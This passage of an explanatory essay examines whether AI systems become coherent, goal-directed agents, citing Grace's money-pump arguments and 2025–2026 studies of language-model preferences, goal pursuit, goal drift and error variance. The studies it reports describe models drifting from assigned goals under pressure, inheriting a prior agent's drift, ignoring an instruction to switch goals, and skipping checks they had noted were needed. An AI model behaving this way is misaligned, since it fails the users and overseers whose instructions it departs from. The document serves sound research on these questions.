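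In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7, and then saves a dollar by agreeing to evenings only. It now pays 6 dollars a week for a worse membership than the one it first bought for 5. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs quality against price.

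Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent that is indifferent between one red ball and anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on valuing the red ball at about twelve blue ones, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. So she thinks pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. This pressure can come from the agent itself, its makers or competition.

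Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by her, lists what an agent needs to reform itself. The agent has to detect the incoherence, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. People still have the Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

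Shah can reply that this applies only to a system that already wants something. The twitching robot has no preferences, so it has nothing to waste and no reason to correct itself. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to such a system, though its makers might change it for their own reasons. Her claim seems right about systems that care about something, but it doesn't explain how a system comes to care about anything.

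### Values that depend on the situation

Even a system with preferences might never become very coherent. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that humans and other animals lack the strong coherence of an expected utility maximiser, and that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is unlikely to produce it. Arbital describes the human mind as a balance of drives that circumstances strengthen or weaken. For example, a man may be thrifty in the supermarket and generous in the pub, with no single rate at which he trades money for other things.

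Whether an agent loses anything by valuing things differently in two situations depends on what passes between them. Grace imagines an agent that values Tuesday's red balls at fifteen blue ones and all other red balls at ten. If it cares about the day it got each ball, it isn't incoherent and has no reason to change. But if the same red ball is worth fifteen blue ones to it on Tuesday and ten on Wednesday, a dealer can sell it the ball for fifteen and buy it back the next day for ten. An AI system that does many short, separate tasks might face little pressure to unify its values, while one that manages a company's money for a year would face more.

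The comparison with humans and animals is weaker evidence. Grace notes that well-designed computers already do things that took people hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

### Agreement among stated preferences

Most measurements of coherence in AI concern language models, which are systems trained to produce text. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured agreement among stated preferences. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ to each outcome, so that

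$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model is more likely to choose $x$ the further $x$'s average utility is above $y$'s.

The fit was better for more capable models. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular less than 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

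These results cover models available in early 2025 and concern agreement among answers given at one time. The same researchers also asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. The more capable the model, the better its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, the pattern followed by the woman who divided each reward by one plus the delay in days. If a model applied the same curve again on every date, it would abandon its plans as she did. Its answers on one day could therefore become more orderly while its choices over time still conflicted.

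More recent tests of transitivity give similar results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for the small model Qwen 3 8B to a perfect 1.000 for the OpenAI models it tested. All the models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two. (This is a different condition from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom.)

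Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested stated preferences more strictly. They took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, if a model prefers a law that tolerates private worship to some unrelated outcome, it should still prefer the law if it protects public worship as well. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's preference never fell as the versions became more desirable.

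| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering helped every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5 do worse. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. The models could recognise the better versions, since they almost always picked them in direct comparisons. The models did much worse on religion and personal freedom than on the survival of living things.

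The test is strict, because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a model fail a comparison. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its preference never falls. This leniency may have helped Opus 4.6, whose preferences changed little between the worst and best versions. Still, a model that prefers $A$ to $B$ and an improved $A$ to $A$, but $B$ to the improved $A$, has the same kind of circular preferences as the coffee drinker.

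Random errors could explain some inconsistent choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random errors could explain all of them. Suppose a model has one ranking but makes random errors. If it picks $A$ over $B$ 80 per cent of the time and $B$ over $C$ 70 per cent of the time, it should pick $A$ over $C$ at least 80 per cent of the time. Across seven openly available models and four tasks, they found more violations of this pattern than random errors around any single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

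They suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each internally consistent. Suppose it uses $A>B>C$, $B>C>A$ and $C>A>B$ equally often. It will pick $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, each two thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. But these rankings needn't be competing values, since Qwen 2.5 14B's answers fitted about three rankings even when the question was which of two American cities had more people.

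This result is compatible with high transitivity scores. A model that picks $A$ over $B$ 90 per cent of the time, $B$ over $C$ 90 per cent of the time, and $A$ over $C$ only 60 per cent of the time has no circular preferences but still fails Chawla and colleagues' test.

The way a choice is described can also affect what a model chooses. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term benefits in eight scenarios. In some models, the share of long-term choices varied by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while in others it hardly changed.

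### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If an agent wants the outcomes it ranks highly, it should put more effort into work that would bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities to each model's stated choices, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking.

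Other language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, no better than chance. Work done after the researchers instead added an appeal to do well won 76.8 per cent, so the models had room to improve. Models did worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so promised outcomes could also affect quality.

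This experiment tested whether stated preferences motivate work and found no sign that they did. The preferences may still matter elsewhere, for example when a model has to choose what to do and not just how well to do it. But the result is a reason for caution about Grace's argument, because a system can give orderly answers about what it prefers without caring about the outcomes in a way that would lead it to correct inconsistencies that leave it worse off.

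### Pursuit of an assigned goal

Users usually tell a model what to achieve, so we can also ask how well it pursues a goal that someone else has set. Failure alone doesn't reveal much, because the task may be too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models did with what they were able to do. If $R$ is the average result, their score is

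$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use of abilities}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15 centimetres, and the model could reach 17 if it measured as well as it can, but it actually reaches 16.5. It has achieved 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres of improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.75. The researchers estimated each model's ability by testing it on the parts of the task separately.

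Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. All eight measured blocks less often when the measurement was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of the models.

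Newer models have since replaced all of these. The experiment also measured only how well the models pursued the goal in their instructions. A model that had learned in training to finish quickly might have been pursuing that other goal very well when it stopped measuring.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the environment to make a means to the goal useless. They had the openly available model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the target. When they removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs. So it mostly treated the key as a means, much as the mouse stopped adapting to the ice when its position no longer affected whether it got cheese.

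The key still attracted the model somewhat, even when it was useless. Without the door, 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the target slightly less often than when there was no key.

### Keeping a goal over a long task

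Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well models keep pursuing a goal over time. They had four models run a simulated investment fund with goals such as minimising carbon emissions, and used emails and news reports to pressure them to do the opposite. In some runs, a model first had to pursue profit as a means to its main goal and then switch back.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. To find out why, the researchers replaced those rounds with filler of the same length, which caused little drift. When they instead inserted meaningless replies into the model's record of its own behaviour, its later performance worsened as they added more. They took this as tentative evidence that models drift by continuing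 the pattern of their earlier actions.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of them drifted noticeably over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, many adopted some of its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal across versions of the test.

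The new model may continue the pattern of choices in the record as if it had made them itself, although another model did. Its choices are then consistent with the earlier ones but not with its instructions. Keeping the same model and changing its instructions also caused problems. After models had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers told them to minimise emissions instead, but Qwen3-235B and the version of Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit.

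### Repeatability of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models make the same mistakes each time. They gave the same questions to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, as when the model always chooses the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from answering differently on different attempts. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error.

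They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

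Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the variance itself is smaller. If one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, variance makes up 25 per cent of its error. If a better model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06, the share is 60 per cent, although its answers vary less. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

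They infer that very capable systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference goes somewhat beyond the measurements. An agent can want the right answer every time and still make different mistakes, as a student might on a hard exam. The timer that ran its heater every night made the same mistake on every mild night, but that didn't show it wanted the room too hot. The researchers also worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve.

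### One system, several scores

An AI system can be coherent by some measures and not by others. For example, an AI travel agent might always rank cities in the same order, and Mazeika and colleagues would find its stated preferences coherent. If it checks only two airlines for the cheapest flight when it could easily check ten, Everitt and colleagues would find that it didn't make full use of its abilities. If it never forgets the customer's request, even over a week of emails, Menon and colleagues would see no drift. And if it makes a different mistake each time it plans a complicated journey, Hägele and colleagues would attribute most of its error to variance.

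The results on model size can also be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues counted circular preferences across models with very different abilities. Ajayi and colleagues used a stricter test and found no steady improvement with size among three members of the GPT-5.4 family. They also suggest that makers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Hägele and colleagues measured how a model's errors divide into systematic and random parts.

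These differences may also reflect where incoherence hurts a model's performance. Developers train models to complete tasks, and a model that forgets what it was doing will often fail. But it usually loses nothing if it ranks a law on religious freedom above some alternative, then ranks an improved version of the law below that alternative. Given Arbital's exception for harmless incoherence, we would expect more progress on forgetting than on inconsistent rankings. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly. Researchers could do so by training copies of the same model on similar tasks, making inconsistent choices hurt performance for only some of the copies, and seeing whether those copies become more consistent in situations they weren't trained on.
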